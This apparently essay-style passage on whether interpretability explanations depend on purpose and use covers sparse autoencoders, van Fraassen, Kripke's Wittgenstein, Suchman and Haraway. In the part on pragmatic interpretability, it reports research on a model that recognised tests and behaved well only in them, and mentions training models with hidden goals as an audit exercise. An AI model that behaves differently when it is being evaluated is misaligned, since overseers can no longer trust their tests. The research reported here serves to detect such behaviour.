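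A network's features can get plausible labels even when the network has learned nothing. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, some trained normally and others with random weights. An automated system then labelled the features and tested how well the labels predicted activations. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models.

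The reason is probably that text has patterns before any network processes it. The word "Tuesday" enters a random network as a list of numbers unique to that word, and random arithmetic scrambles the list without erasing it. An autoencoder can learn to recognise the scrambled version, and the label "Tuesday" will predict the resulting feature's activations very well. The label is accurate even though the untrained network has not learned to do anything with the day of the week. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores on such tests do not guarantee that the features are ones the model learned and uses in its computation.

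Good predictions of what activates a feature are therefore weak evidence about how a model works. An intervention is a harder test, because a random model has no correct answer to change. In a trained model, substituting California for Texas changes the answer to a particular city. Sutter and colleagues' test on new names similarly separated trained from random models, because it required something that only training could have provided.

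The choice of data can mislead researchers about trained networks too. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 by Tolga Bolukbasi and others, who studied the language model BERT. They found that a neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept when they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly in one collection, and for a different concept when they used another collection. The same would probably have happened with neuron 4e:55. Researchers might have named it "cat face" if their photographs had included no cars, or called it a car detector if they had included no animals.

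In a mixture-of-experts model, a router determines which tokens each neuron receives. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two such models looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens routed to them. They looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the same tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. It is unknown whether this is also true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

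Some labels are still better than others. Someone who called 4e:55 a cat detector after looking only at a collection without cars could discover the mistake by testing the label on cars. A broader collection, a closer look at weak activations, or an intervention can show that a label is too narrow. If the meaning came only from interpreters, there would be no reason for some labels to keep failing such tests while others let researchers write text that activates a neuron more strongly than billions of tokens of ordinary writing. This is a smaller version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no miracles" argument, and it works better here because it only has to show that some labels are more accurate than others.

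A label is supported only over the range of inputs where it has done well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that researchers wanted interpretability to explain, and if possible anticipate, the unexpected and sometimes harmful things that models do in unfamiliar situations. A neuron labelled from ordinary text may behave differently in those situations, where its label has been tested least.

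## Whether an explanation can be judged apart from its purpose

Whether "John" is a useful label for a neuron depends on what a researcher wants to find out. Purpose-dependence, the weakest of the three situated claims, holds that the usefulness of explanations in general depends on purpose in this way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, developed this idea into a formal theory that can separate what depends on the person asking from what depends on the thing they ask about.

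### Explanations as answers

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and one sentence can express many why-questions. Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. They may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. They may also want different kinds of reason, such as the events that led to the warping, the magnetic field that allowed those events to have this effect, or the function the warping serves in the station.

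A why-question therefore has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A why-question Q has three parts: P, X and R. P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts. "Because A" is a direct answer to Q if A stands in the relation R to P and X. The answer is true if A and P are true and all the other alternatives in X are false. Some questions should be rejected rather than answered. For example, if Peter and Paul have the same illness, nobody can explain why Peter has it rather than Paul.

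### One refusal, three correct answers

A bank could use a single neuron to decide on loans. Suppose training has given it these weights, with all money in thousands of pounds:

score = income + 3 × years in current job − 2 × debt − loan requested

The bank lends if the score is zero or more. Ana earns 30, has been in her job for two years, owes 10 and asks for 20. Her score is 30 + 6 − 20 − 20 = −4, so the bank refuses. The table compares her application with three that would succeed.

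| Application | Income | Years in job | Debt | Loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 30 | 2 | 10 | 20 | −4 |
| Ben today | 30 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Ana a year ago | 30 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Ana today, smaller loan | 30 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The explanation for a bank's refusal to lend Ana 20,000 depends on what the refusal is compared with. The bank refused Ana and not Ben because Ben has been in his job three years longer. It refused her today, when it would have accepted the same request a year ago, because her debt has grown from 4,000 to 10,000. It refused to lend her 20,000, when it would have lent her 15,000, because each extra thousand lowers her score by a point and she was four points short.

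All three answers are correct and follow from the same four weights, but they are not interchangeable. Ana's debt explains why the decision changed over the year. It doesn't explain why the bank treated her differently from Ben, who owes just as much. If the bank had refused Ben too, there would be no difference in treatment to explain.

The relevance relation also matters. If Ana asks why the bank refused instead of lending, she may want a reason she can act on this month. Her debt and the size of the loan might qualify, but her time in the job would not.

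### Can anything count as a reason?

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes their example, a relation of "astral influence" under which the positions of heavenly bodies explain when a person dies. If any relation is allowed, any true statement can explain any other, and a bank could offer any true statement as its reason. The theory would then be far too permissive, like Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps.

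Van Fraassen could reply that accepted science rules out astral influence. Kitcher and Salmon answer that adding such constraints would commit him to the view that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he would not want to accept. The problem is less severe for neural networks, because anyone with access to a network can change an input and run it again. A relation that admits only factors that change the output when altered would exclude the planets, unless they were an input to the network.

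Once the question is clear, some answers are still better than others. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. "Janet is a woman" might seem to explain why the university rejected Janet, but "Janet applied in history" is a better answer because it makes the other one irrelevant:

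Pr(rejected | history and woman) = Pr(rejected | history)

Whether this equation holds depends on the admissions figures, not on who is asking. However, van Fraassen gives no formula for combining this test with others, such as how likely an answer is to be true, and he lets the context determine which background facts to use.

### From philosophy to software

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, brought this theory into machine learning. They observed that explanation software usually offered a few familiar forms, such as decision trees. They proposed that the designer first work out with the user which relevance relation the user has in mind, then either build a program that gives explanations of that kind or argue that this is impossible. A chemist whose network classifies molecules might ask for explanations in terms of molecular substructures and specify them in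 a chemical query language. A forensic expert might want arguments for and against a conclusion. Naik and Turán concede that this postpones the problem, since someone still has to specify the relation, just as someone has to choose the specification for a compact proof.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical version in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They advise designers to ask who needs an explanation, what it should explain, and how to deliver it. Those who need one may be developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, or subjects, the people a decision affects. "What" covers whether the explanation concerns one decision or the model's general behaviour, and whether it describes inputs and outputs or internal mechanisms. It also covers how much access to the model a method requires and the resources it needs. "How" includes choices such as whether to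 provide a short text or a confidence score. Dhar and colleagues recommend circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders only for developers. For subjects, they recommend counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

Ana is a subject, and "the bank would have lent you 16" is a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't explain why Ben succeeded. Ana had three questions with three different answers, so a designer who knows only which group a person belongs to may still answer the wrong question. Only user studies can show how often this happens.

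### Google DeepMind changes its aim

Interpretability researchers disagree about purposes too. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Newer models showed safety-relevant behaviour that earlier ones had not, so researchers could now study it directly. The team and others had made disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

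The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would be evidence of progress towards the goal.

The main example in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's work on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on a prompt stating that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and the rate rose to about 8%. The method required only one pair of prompts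 and no knowledge of how the rest of the model worked.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. In early 2024 it worked on making them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but it could not tell how much a given amount of error mattered for anything it wanted to do. Proxy tasks were more informative. How useful the autoencoders were depended on what they were used for. According to Nanda, they were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

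Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by results on tasks too.

### Replies from the ambitious side

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) replied within days that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding would help researchers predict whether a safety method will keep working on future models, because someone who fixes software by switching settings until the fault disappears can't tell when it will come back.

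Anthropic's figure of 8% is useful only if the subtraction did what the researchers intended, which depends on what happens inside the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty in such work is checking that the intervention really removes the model's awareness of the test, and that the new behaviour is not a side effect.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in the ambitious programme. For example, they can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs well. The 2022 circuit for sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the comparison is not exact because the team trains its models specifically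 to be interpretable. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can think of.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh raises a different objection, that judging research by its use rewards intervention over understanding. On this view, researchers who try to track both what they have learned about a model and whether a chosen measure has improved will end up tracking only the measure, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress. One example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which train a model to describe activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but they can include things that the activations do not encode.

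The pragmatic approach partly answers this question by testing understanding with proxy tasks. For example, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group has to discover it. A correct prediction about an intervention also counts as evidence of understanding. But Google DeepMind aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task, and recommends moving on if researchers can't find one. Under that rule, researchers would probably abandon a discovery whose use becomes clear only after ten years.

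*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) shows that someone can accept much of the pragmatic diagnosis and still want deep theory. A few months before the announcement, Potts wrote that gains in safety had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for instance, OpenAI seems to have found and fixed the problem without identifying any circuit. But Potts expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and would therefore invest in interpretability for the long term.

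In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director likewise describes the search for mechanistic explanations as an ambitious bet, and intends to use the explanations to detect and address misalignment. So the ambitious side has practical purposes too. The two sides disagree mainly about which questions will matter, how soon, and whether partial understanding will be enough to answer them.

### A theory of how networks learn

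In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They hope it will predict how training proceeds, how well the trained network performs, and the broad properties of its weights and activations.

One success concerns the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the weights. In a standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, meaning that they have more neurons in each layer. Theorists write the rate as

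η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and calculate which exponent c, along with similar exponents for other settings, will let very wide networks keep learning new features. With these exponents, the best η₀ stays almost the same as width increases, so engineers can find it on a small, cheap network and reuse it on a large one. The mathematics describes the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

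The theory would leave a lot out on purpose. Simon and colleagues point out that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They want accurate predictions of averages and other broad statistics, not an account of every weight. They also expect the theory to be too low-level to answer questions about semantic meaning on its own, and compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory might show when features should be linear, which Sutter and colleagues could not justify formally. For the bank, it might predict how much more accurate a model would become with twice as many past loans to learn from, but it would not explain why the bank refused Ana and not Ben.

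### Fixing the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which explanation might depend on people's interests. Interests clearly affect which question someone asks, and traditional theories of explanation can accept this. Interests might also affect whether something counts as an explanation even after the question is fully specified, which would be much more damaging to those theories.

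The encyclopedia reads van Fraassen as making the more damaging claim. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same 1980 book, he allows that scientists may be able to state their theories in language that does not depend on context, but calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent". In his formal theory, however, context supplies the topic, the contrast class, the relevance relation and the background information. Once these are fixed, whether "because A" is a direct answer no longer depends on the listener.

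Suppose Cara also earns 30 and asks for 20, but has been in her job for four years and owes 7. Her score is 8, so the bank lends to her. Why did it refuse Ana and not Cara? With either Cara's job history or Cara's debt, Ana would have scored 2 and got the loan. But with either Ana's job history or Ana's debt, Cara would still have scored 2, and the bank would still have lent to her. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a reason. Both differences qualify if a reason is a change that would have been enough for Ana to succeed, but neither does if it is a difference that Cara could not have succeeded without.

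The topic and contrast class are the same in both cases, and only the relevance relation differs. People have to choose between the two definitions, but anyone who applies the same definition to the same weights will get the same result, so applying it can be a completely formal part of an explanation.

### One account for every question

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that any person could use a full formal explanation to answer every question people might ask, even with plenty of time for each one. To answer perfectly, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. This doubt matters because an explanation that could answer every question might seem not to depend on a purpose.

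That standard is too strict for some questions. Running the model on Ana's and Ben's applications, and on mixtures of the two, is enough to explain why the bank refused Ana and not Ben. But a few runs cannot settle whether a model would ever deceive its users, because the answer depends on every possible input. Pragmatic methods therefore suit questions about particular cases, and the best reason to keep the ambitious aim is to answer questions about all cases.

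Rao's complexity gap theorem also limits what a single explanation can do. If the shortest program that computes a model is too long to read, any readable explanation must differ from the model on some inputs. Some readers may need to know what the model does on those inputs, so which errors are acceptable depends on what each reader uses the explanation for.

People could also use many short explanations. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether each small region of the data might have an explanation while the whole has none. In the XOR network, the descriptions for low, middle and high sums combine into one short rule. The descriptions for a large model might not combine into anything shorter than a list of them. Each could still be correct and formal, and a person with a particular question would need only the relevant one.

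Some questions about the model concern its origin rather than its computation. Ana might ask why each year in a job is worth three points. At one bank, training might have produced that weight because past borrowers with short job histories often failed to repay. At another, an engineer might have typed in the same number. The two networks would be identical, so Ana could not tell from a description of the network alone which explanation was correct. A formal account could explain the weight at the first bank, but it would have to include the training data and procedure.

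Ana might also ask whether the bank should count time in a job at all. Van Fraassen notes that we can answer "Why does the blood circulate?" by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, the weight of 3 is part of how the network reaches its decisions, but it doesn't show what the bank wants the rule to achieve. Two banks could use the same network with different aims, and the rule might serve one bank well and the other badly.

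## Meaning as use, and whether the situation can be formalised

Two banks can run identical networks for different purposes, and only what the banks do distinguishes the two cases. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) argued that the meaning of words similarly depends on their use. The situated view of explanation draws heavily on that argument.

Wittgenstein starts by criticising the idea that every word gets its meaning by naming something. In one example, a customer's slip reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds the colour next to "red" on a chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. This describes everything the shopkeeper does with the word "five", and asking which object it stands for adds nothing. Wittgenstein concludes that for a large class of cases, though not all, "the meaning of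 a word is its use in the language".

He makes a similar point about machinery. A rod is a brake lever only in combination with the rest of the mechanism, and on its own it could be anything or nothing. In the same way, the XOR network's output of 1 means "lamp on" only because of the wiring beyond the network.

### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning number series challenges the claim, which a formalist might make, that a rule at least has a definite meaning before anyone applies it. The pupil learns to continue series on orders such as "+2", with exercises and tests up to 1000. When asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. He has understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because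 they fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's.

The teacher can say that the order meant writing 1002 after 1000, but the teacher probably never thought about that step, and certainly not about every later one. The teacher had in mind a rule from which all the steps follow, and the disagreement is about which steps follow from it.

Saul Kripke turned this example into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works as follows:

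x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic then argues in five steps:

1. All your past answers fit both rules.
2. If you meant plus and not quus, some fact about you must make that true.
3. This fact must pick out plus for every pair of numbers, and it must show why you ought to answer 125, as well as why you will.
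4. No fact about your behaviour or your mind does both.
5. So there is no fact about what you meant by "plus", and by the same reasoning there is none about what you mean by any word now.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic allows you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind. The sceptic doubts whether there was anything definite to remember.

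The fourth step needs the most argument. You might say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which differs from counting only for heaps larger than any you have come across. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule you offer to explain "count" in the same way. Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable", but thought that no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded could refute it.

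### What a person or a machine would do

The best-known reply appeals to dispositions, or what a person would do in given circumstances. On this view, you mean plus if you would answer any addition question with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections. First, some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that this person means plus and gets it wrong, but the dispositional view implies that they mean some other function and get it right. Third, meaning is supposed to settle what you should answer, and a disposition only concerns what you would answer.

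Simon Blackburn responded to the first objection by comparing people with a glass. A glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, so perhaps we can also speak of the answers you would give to questions you will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, while you might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers of any length. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show how well you play now.

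Wittgenstein points out that a machine's construction does not settle how it will behave, because real parts bend, break off and melt. He agrees that its movements can seem to be in it from the start, but when we ignore what can happen to the parts, we are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol from which we have learned to derive movements. In these terms, a network's list of weights is the symbol, and the chip that runs it is the machine.

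Kripke pursued the question in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs from a transcript. The example is a device that multiplies. "Nultiplying" means giving the product when the numbers are below N and 0 otherwise, where N is a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter numbers for which the two functions differ, and a device with limited memory could not multiply them anyway. The natural reply is that the device would give the product if it had enough memory and never malfunctioned. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and a physical description of the device does not include what it is supposed to do. The same behaviour can be a fault in a multiplier and correct in a nultiplier. We usually settle the matter by asking what the designers intended, but an identical object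 that had fallen from the sky would have no designers. The argument is related to the claim that a warming rock implements any computation, but it does not require a strange labelling of the device's states.

Part of the problem disappears for small networks, because a computer can run a largest-number network on every possible sequence. The problem of error remains, because a typical network gets a few sequences wrong, and one could equally describe it as computing a slightly different function perfectly. Its wrong answers count as errors because the researchers set the task of finding the largest number.

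That answer applies to the task but not to the network's inner steps, since nobody designed those. There is no designer whose intention would make it true that the attention head is supposed to copy the largest number and sometimes fails, though it is natural to say this. Training might take the designer's place, because it kept changes that lowered the loss. Burgess would probably resist this, since he holds that biologists can say an evolved heart pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood. Some philosophers, however, think that a history of selection does give a part its function. If they are right, an account of what a neuron is for would have to include the network's training as well as its weights.

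A formalist can accept most of this. The weights determine an output for every input, but calling an output a mistake also requires a specification, as the work on compact proofs showed.

### What people agree on

In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We are entitled to say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough and the wrong ones look like slips in a procedure we share. This practice is useful because it helps us choose a grocer who will count five apples as we do. Wittgenstein says that a person can follow a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. Nobody can follow a rule privately, because then thinking one was following it would be the same as following it.

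The difficulty is that a community, too, has answered only finitely many questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sceptic can ask which fact about the community settles the standard its members apply. And if there are no facts about rules, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether Jones complies with the community's standard.

*Philosophical Investigations* suggests a different response to the paradox, which Wittgenstein says rests on the mistaken assumption that following a rule always involves interpreting it. An interpretation only replaces one expression of the rule with another, so it "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". At some point a person runs out of reasons and simply acts, as training and custom have taught. Philosophers still disagree about whether Wittgenstein answers Kripke's sceptic or merely declines to argue.

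These arguments only partly support the situated view. Kripke's sceptical argument applies to every kind of meaning, including that of formulas, proofs and ordinary conversation, so it gives no special reason to distrust formal explanations. Wittgenstein's remarks do support the claim that correctness depends on a shared practice, but that practice belongs to a whole community. When Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin", the word already has a use in English, whether or not anyone reads the answer. Constitution by use therefore goes beyond Wittgenstein when applied to language models, although it fits the XOR network, whose ones and zeros have no use until somebody connects them to something.

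### Two users and a photocopier

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), published as a book in 1987, Lucy Suchman looked for the source of meaning by filming people at work. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was examining a common assumption in artificial intelligence that people act by carrying out plans and understand one another by recognising each other's plans. Users had complained that a large Xerox photocopier was too complicated. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. They were visibly confused, and she was just as confused about what was going wrong, so for the main study she videotaped first-time users of the same copier after engineers had added a computerised help system.

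The help system was built on the assumption that users had plans. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983) describes what was probably the same program. Users only had to describe the original and the copies they wanted. The program then worked out how to do the job and showed instructions one display at a time. Sensors registered some of the users' actions, such as closing a cover. After each of these, the program checked the procedure's steps from last to first until it found one whose conditions the machine met.

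Many users worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns. The table shows these columns for a successful attempt to copy pages from a bound journal.

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Users' actions that the machine could not detect | One user reads the instructions aloud while the other struggles with a latch and asks what a "registration guide" is |
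| Users' actions that the machine could detect | Raising the document handler, closing the cover, pressing Start |
| Effects that the users could see | The next display |
| The designers' rationale | Instructions for placing the document and closing the cover |

The machine detected three events, but almost everything that made the users' behaviour intelligible is in the first column. The users looked for the document cover in the wrong place, then found it, and decided that the registration guide must be "this line thingy here".

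Even so, the system could seem to understand its users. When the same pair decided to repeat the job at a reduced size, the program skipped the instructions they had already followed and told them to press Start, as one of them had predicted. It did this because the cover was still closed, which the designers had assumed meant the user was ready to print. The program had no record of what the pair had done.

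That kind of assumption caused trouble in another case. Two users had made loose copies of a bound document and were using them to make two-sided copies. The pages came out in the wrong order, and the users tried again to correct the fault. The machine could not detect what was printed on a page, so its state did not show that anything had gone wrong. Because the program chose its instructions by matching that state to the steps of the plan, they did not take the fault into account.

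Suchman found a more general problem with the sequence of displays. Each new display implied that everything the user had done so far was right, including actions the machine could not detect. For example, the machine could not detect whether there was a document on the glass. A user who closed the cover over an empty glass would still have been told to press Start, and could reasonably have taken this as confirmation that the previous steps were right.

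Suchman concluded that plans neither determine what people do nor adequately describe it afterwards. A plan is like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. Similarly, the instruction to centre a page over the registration guide relies on the user to find the guide.

Suchman thought the machine's basic problem was the attempt to settle in advance what instructions and actions would mean in every situation. The study covered one machine, and a critic could say that this machine merely lacked sensors, since a camera would have detected the page order and a microphone would have picked up the users' questions.

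Suchman also recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper reason. This is good evidence that people can construct meaning in an interaction without help from the other side. But it is awkward for anyone who thinks that meaning is simply whatever arises in use, because the students were, in an obvious sense, wrong to think that someone had advised them.

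### Two views of context

The computer scientist Paul Dourish generalised Suchman's contrast in a 2004 article, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*. Designers wanted devices that responded to their surroundings, such as phones that fell silent in meetings. Dourish identified four assumptions behind most of this work and proposed an alternative to each.

| Context as information | Context as interaction |
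|---|---|
| Context is information that a program can store | Context is a relation, so a thing is context only for some particular activity |
| Designers can say in advance what counts as context | What counts is settled as the activity goes on |
| What counts stays the same from one occasion to the next | What counts is particular to each occasion |
| Context is separate from the activity that takes place in it | Context arises from the activity, and people keep it in being |

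A program can store the fact that the photocopier's cover is closed, but whether this matters, and whether it means "ready to print", depends on what the users are doing.

Pafla and colleagues illustrate the second view with a wave travelling round a stadium. Where people sit and what they can see are part of the wave's context, while their clothes and personalities are not, and this division exists only because of the wave. They argue that enlarging a language model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) and putting more information into it will miss the source of relevance, which is practice.

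### Adding the situation to the model

The strongest formalist reply is to include the situation in the formal account. If the weights θ do not determine what an output means, perhaps the weights and the use u determine it together:

meaning = F(θ, u)

For the lamp, u would include the wiring and the convention that 1 stands for "on". For the two banks, θ is the same and u differs. Anyone who thinks use fixes meaning seems committed to some such F, since otherwise two identical networks with identical uses could differ in meaning. The formalist would then only need to write down u and F.

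Critics object that nobody can finish writing down u. It cannot contain every fact about the world, so someone must select the relevant ones, and relevance depends on the situation. The closed cover is relevant if the users are about to print. Whether they are about to print depends on whether the last copies came out right, which depends on what they wanted the copies for. A rule for selecting the relevant facts has to refer to a wider context, and selecting the relevant facts about that context requires another rule.

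Hubert Dreyfus had used this argument against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A program must identify its situation before it can pick out the relevant facts, but it needs relevant facts to identify the situation. Programmers could supply a list of typical situations, but the program would need a broader context to choose from the list. Dreyfus argued that either this series of contexts never ends, or the program must recognise an ultimate context without further help. He thought people avoid the problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing have already placed them in a situation where some things matter. Suchman, whose thesis committee included Dreyfus, likewise called the open-endedness of context an intractable problem for any project that fixes the significance of instructions in advance.

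This regress has the same structure as the one about "count" and "quount", and Wittgenstein's response to that one suggests where this argument goes too far. The regress proves that people cannot apply every rule by consulting another rule, but it does not prove that every formal system needs a rule to pick out relevant facts. For Wittgenstein, a person's reasons end in trained reactions. A neural network also uses no rule about which rule to apply, because it only multiplies and adds numbers that training has set. The regress is therefore a good argument against lists of facts and hand-written rules of relevance, but a much weaker one against formal systems in general.

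### Learning context from records of use

Language models provide a test, because nobody gives them a list of situations. They are mostly trained to predict the next token in text people have written. They also contain no fixed table of what is relevant to what, since how much attention a token gets depends on the other tokens present, as it did even in the largest-number networks.

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing whether programs can work out what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. To cover such cases by hand, a programmer would have to write down facts about trophies, suitcases and a vast number of other things, along with rules for when each fact matters. The best program in a 2016 contest on similar sentences got 58% right.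 By 2019, language models with some extra training on such sentences scored above 90%. Some of the sentences were easier than they looked, because one candidate goes better with the other words. But chatbots now routinely resolve references like these in ordinary conversation, which no set of hand-written rules ever managed.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a formal system cannot handle relevance unless it has a human body and upbringing. It is much weaker evidence against Wittgenstein's view. He says he would use examples and practice to teach the concept "same" to someone who lacked it, and that he would not be communicating less than he knew himself. He also imagines people whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions, and says this is too irregular for us to call it a language. If language requires regular use, then records of use should contain patterns that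 a statistical method can find.

The patterns include some of what people count as correct. Wittgenstein notes that an observer can often distinguish mistakes from correct play by how the players behave, as when someone corrects a slip of the tongue. A model trained on arithmetic lessons could learn that 125 usually follows "68 + 57 =", and that teachers object to 5. Kripke's sceptic would reply that predicting people's objections does not make 5 the wrong answer. A finite record also fits many continuations. Which one a network learns depends on its design and training as well as the record, and if two models continued differently, people would have to judge which was right.

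Text also leaves out much of what filled Suchman's first column, such as the pointing and the struggle with the latch. Recordings could capture more of this, so it is a limit of present data and perhaps not of the method. A harder problem is that a system changes the use it was trained on. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied the online game *League of Legends*, where an automated system punishes "toxic" behaviour with penalties ranging from chat bans to permanent suspension. Its decisions prompted discussions on a forum run by the game's maker, where players worked out together what counted as toxic, how the system had reached its decisions, and what a punished player should do next. Through these discussions they learned the community's standards and helped to maintain them. A formal account could include this feedback, but no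 record made before the system was running would contain it.

Use may therefore fix meaning, and a formal system may still be able to capture that use statistically, at least in large part. This helps the formalist, because it removes the main reason for thinking that F could not exist. Defenders of the situated view can reply that the system learned from what people did, and that no one derived the result from a description of the network alone. They can also question how much the formalist has explained. The best available approximation to F is a language model with billions of weights, but a full formal explanation has to be simpler than the weights it accounts for. The formalist would be explaining what one network's outputs mean by relying on a second network that nobody has explained either.

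## The claim that explanations do not exist before interpretation

In the strongest version of constitution by use, an explanation, the thing it explains and the person who explains it all take shape together when somebody interprets a model. Morreale and colleagues defend this view of explainable AI with ideas from feminist philosophy and quantum physics. The view conflicts with writing meaning as a function of the weights and their use, which assumes that the two exist separately and that one can describe each on its own.

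### Seeing from somewhere

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) criticised the idea of an observer who sees everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". One of her examples is a National Geographic volume with colour pictures of the outer planets. The pictures are digital signals that people have reassembled and coloured, though readers seem to be looking at the planets themselves. Living eyes are not neutral either. A dog has few cells for colour vision and a large part of its brain for smell, so a dog and its owner learn different things from the same walk.

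Haraway was equally critical of scholars who treated scientific claims as nothing but moves in a struggle for power, partly because this gave feminists an excuse not to learn physics. Haraway wanted a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world, from observers who admit that their view is partial. When observers say where they stood and what instrument they used, other people can check the result and object to it.

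A mechanistic interpretability researcher could accept all of this. Someone who calls h₂ the "both" neuron of the XOR network should say which inputs they tried and how they divided the neuron's activations. They can follow that advice and still believe that the network had definite workings before they looked.

### Light through two slits

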